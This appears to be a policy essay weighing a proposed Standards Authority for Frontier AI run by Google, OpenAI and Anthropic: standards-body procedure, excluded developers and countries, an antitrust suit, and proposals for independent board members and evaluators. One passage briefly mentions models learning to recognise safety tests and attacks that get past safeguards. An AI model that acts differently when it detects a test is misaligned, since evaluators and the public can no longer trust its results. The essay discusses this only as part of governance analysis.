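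Outsiders have the most influence while a standard is still a draft, because finished documents are harder to change. ISO and IEC have a fast-track procedure that lets a national body submit an existing standard straight to the enquiry vote. Other countries can then object and ask for changes, but they don't take part in writing the first text. A company could therefore gain a lot of influence by getting its preferred wording into the American standard before most SC 42 members had seen it.

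### Why a small group might do better

Three companies can agree on a standard faster than 45 countries can. In October 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft agreed on a common way for websites to refuse AI training while the IETF's working group was still arguing over its draft. Speed matters more for safety tests than for training opt-outs, because a test that challenges today's models may be useless within a year.

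The companies also know things that a broad committee doesn't, such as which attacks get past their safeguards, how models behave during training and which tests a model has learned to recognise. SAFA could study a model while there is still time to delay its release or add protection. A company will be more willing to allow this if a few people under strict confidentiality rules see the model than if it has to share details with hundreds of committee members, some of whom work for competitors.

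Government oversight may also be less independent than it sounds. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. The state of the Commerce Department's testing centre partly supports this worry. It is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

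But these are arguments for expert staff, secure access and protection from political pressure, none of which requires Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to control the authority. FINRA also relies on industry money and knowledge, yet its rules keep industry members in a minority on its board.

### Who would be missing

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times, Gomez said that AI needs guardrails and that the real dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere has an interest in objecting because it competes with all three companies, but shared standards could still put smaller companies at a disadvantage. If an audit cost $10 million for each new model, Google could easily afford it, while a small competitor might have to cancel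 a release.

Excluding smaller developers from the first assessments would reduce that burden but leave them no obvious way to influence rules that might later apply to them. SAFA's members could set the threshold just below a competitor's next model, or define "frontier" to suit their own products.

Meta's absence is a safety problem as well as a competitive one, because Meta also trains large models. It signed the White House accord, so it may accept outside audits more readily than rules written by its rivals. xAI also signed the accord but isn't among SAFA's founders.

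No Chinese developers are part of SAFA, although Moonshot's best models trail the leading closed ones by only two or three months. If SAFA delayed its members' models by three months over a dangerous ability, a non-member might release a model with the same ability before the delay ended.

Other countries would have no say either, although their hospitals, banks and governments use these companies' models and may run into problems that American testers would miss. The Information's report came two days after 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI.

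*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation isn't enough for AI. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised the industry's self-policing at a conference in Amsterdam. Both were objecting to self-regulation in general. SAFA would answer some of that criticism if outsiders could see its auditors' findings and the founders couldn't overrule those findings, but the reported plan guarantees neither.

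### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days before the plan for SAFA became public, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. The subscribers claimed, according to the Associated Press, that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

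The suit concerns only the slowdown, but SAFA could face a similar claim. If it told its members to hold back their models until an auditor approved them, a customer might argue that three competitors had agreed to delay better products. Requiring a shared test would still be easier to defend than agreeing to pause. The companies could reply that each model needed a safety check and that they had not agreed on prices or release dates.

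American courts usually allow competitors to write standards together, but they examine the process. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit packed a National Fire Protection Association meeting with 230 recruits to stop the association from approving plastic conduit, and won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court refused them immunity from antitrust law. The case also shows that a large membership doesn't prevent companies from swaying a standards body's decisions if they can bring in their own voters.

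Broad participation has a legal advantage, however. A 2004 law lets standards organisations, but not the companies that take part in them, avoid triple damages in many antitrust cases if the organisations notify the government of their work. To qualify, an organisation needs open procedures, a balance of interests, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. INCITS was built to work this way, but a body that three companies control might not qualify.

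SAFA's founders may therefore want either an antitrust exemption or clearer guidance from regulators. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. That seems sensible, because guidance could let companies share test methods and warnings about attacks without letting them agree on when to release their models.

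### What broader bodies could add

Independent board members would be the simplest addition. Universities, consumer groups and standards bodies outside the United States could nominate them, and SAFA could give them a majority, as FINRA does with its public members. The rules would have to define "independent" more strictly than Partnership on AI did when it counted OpenAI as civil society. A sensible definition would at least exclude anyone who works for, owns shares in or sits on the board of a developer or its parent organisation.

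Access Now's experience at Partnership on AI suggests that seats on SAFA's board would matter only if they came with power over important decisions. Independent members should be able to publish a serious disagreement, choose which auditor examines a model, and stop the founders from weakening a threshold just before a release.

Broader bodies could also review the tests, and they could check most methods without access to an unreleased model. Reviewers from MLCommons or SC 42 could run a test of hacking ability on older models to see whether the scores were consistent, the tasks were hard enough and the test covered languages other than English. A few reviewers could examine the secret questions under confidentiality rules, since publishing them would let developers train their models on the answers.

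The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate organisation to accredit and fund evaluators. It objects that safety claims currently rest on tests run by developers or by evaluators they choose. If developers paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the evaluator, a strict evaluator would have less reason to fear losing its next contract. SAFA could adopt this arrangement and still be funded by the industry.

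International recognition would take longer but might interest the companies most, because it could spare them repeating the same audit in every country. Accreditation bodies in many countries already accept one another's approval of auditors. If SAFA used that system instead of inventing its own certificate, a regulator in Japan or Brazil would have more reason to trust the result. OpenAI supports a related project, the Appia Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the foundation will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessments.

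ISO and IEC could require developers to have an outside evaluation and let SAFA specify the test, much as Roberts and Ziosi suggest for faster institutions. In return, they should ask for conditions such as published methods and a right to challenge tests that are too easy. Otherwise ISO and IEC would lend the reputation of their broad membership to rules that three companies wrote for themselves.

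Review and recognition would not oblige Meta to join or stop OpenAI from leaving after a bad result. Governments would have to apply that pressure. The EU can already demand information from all three founders and from Meta, whether or not they belong to SAFA, and it could treat a good SAFA audit as evidence but not proof. In the United States, the companies first asked for federal oversight and planned a private authority only after that attempt failed.
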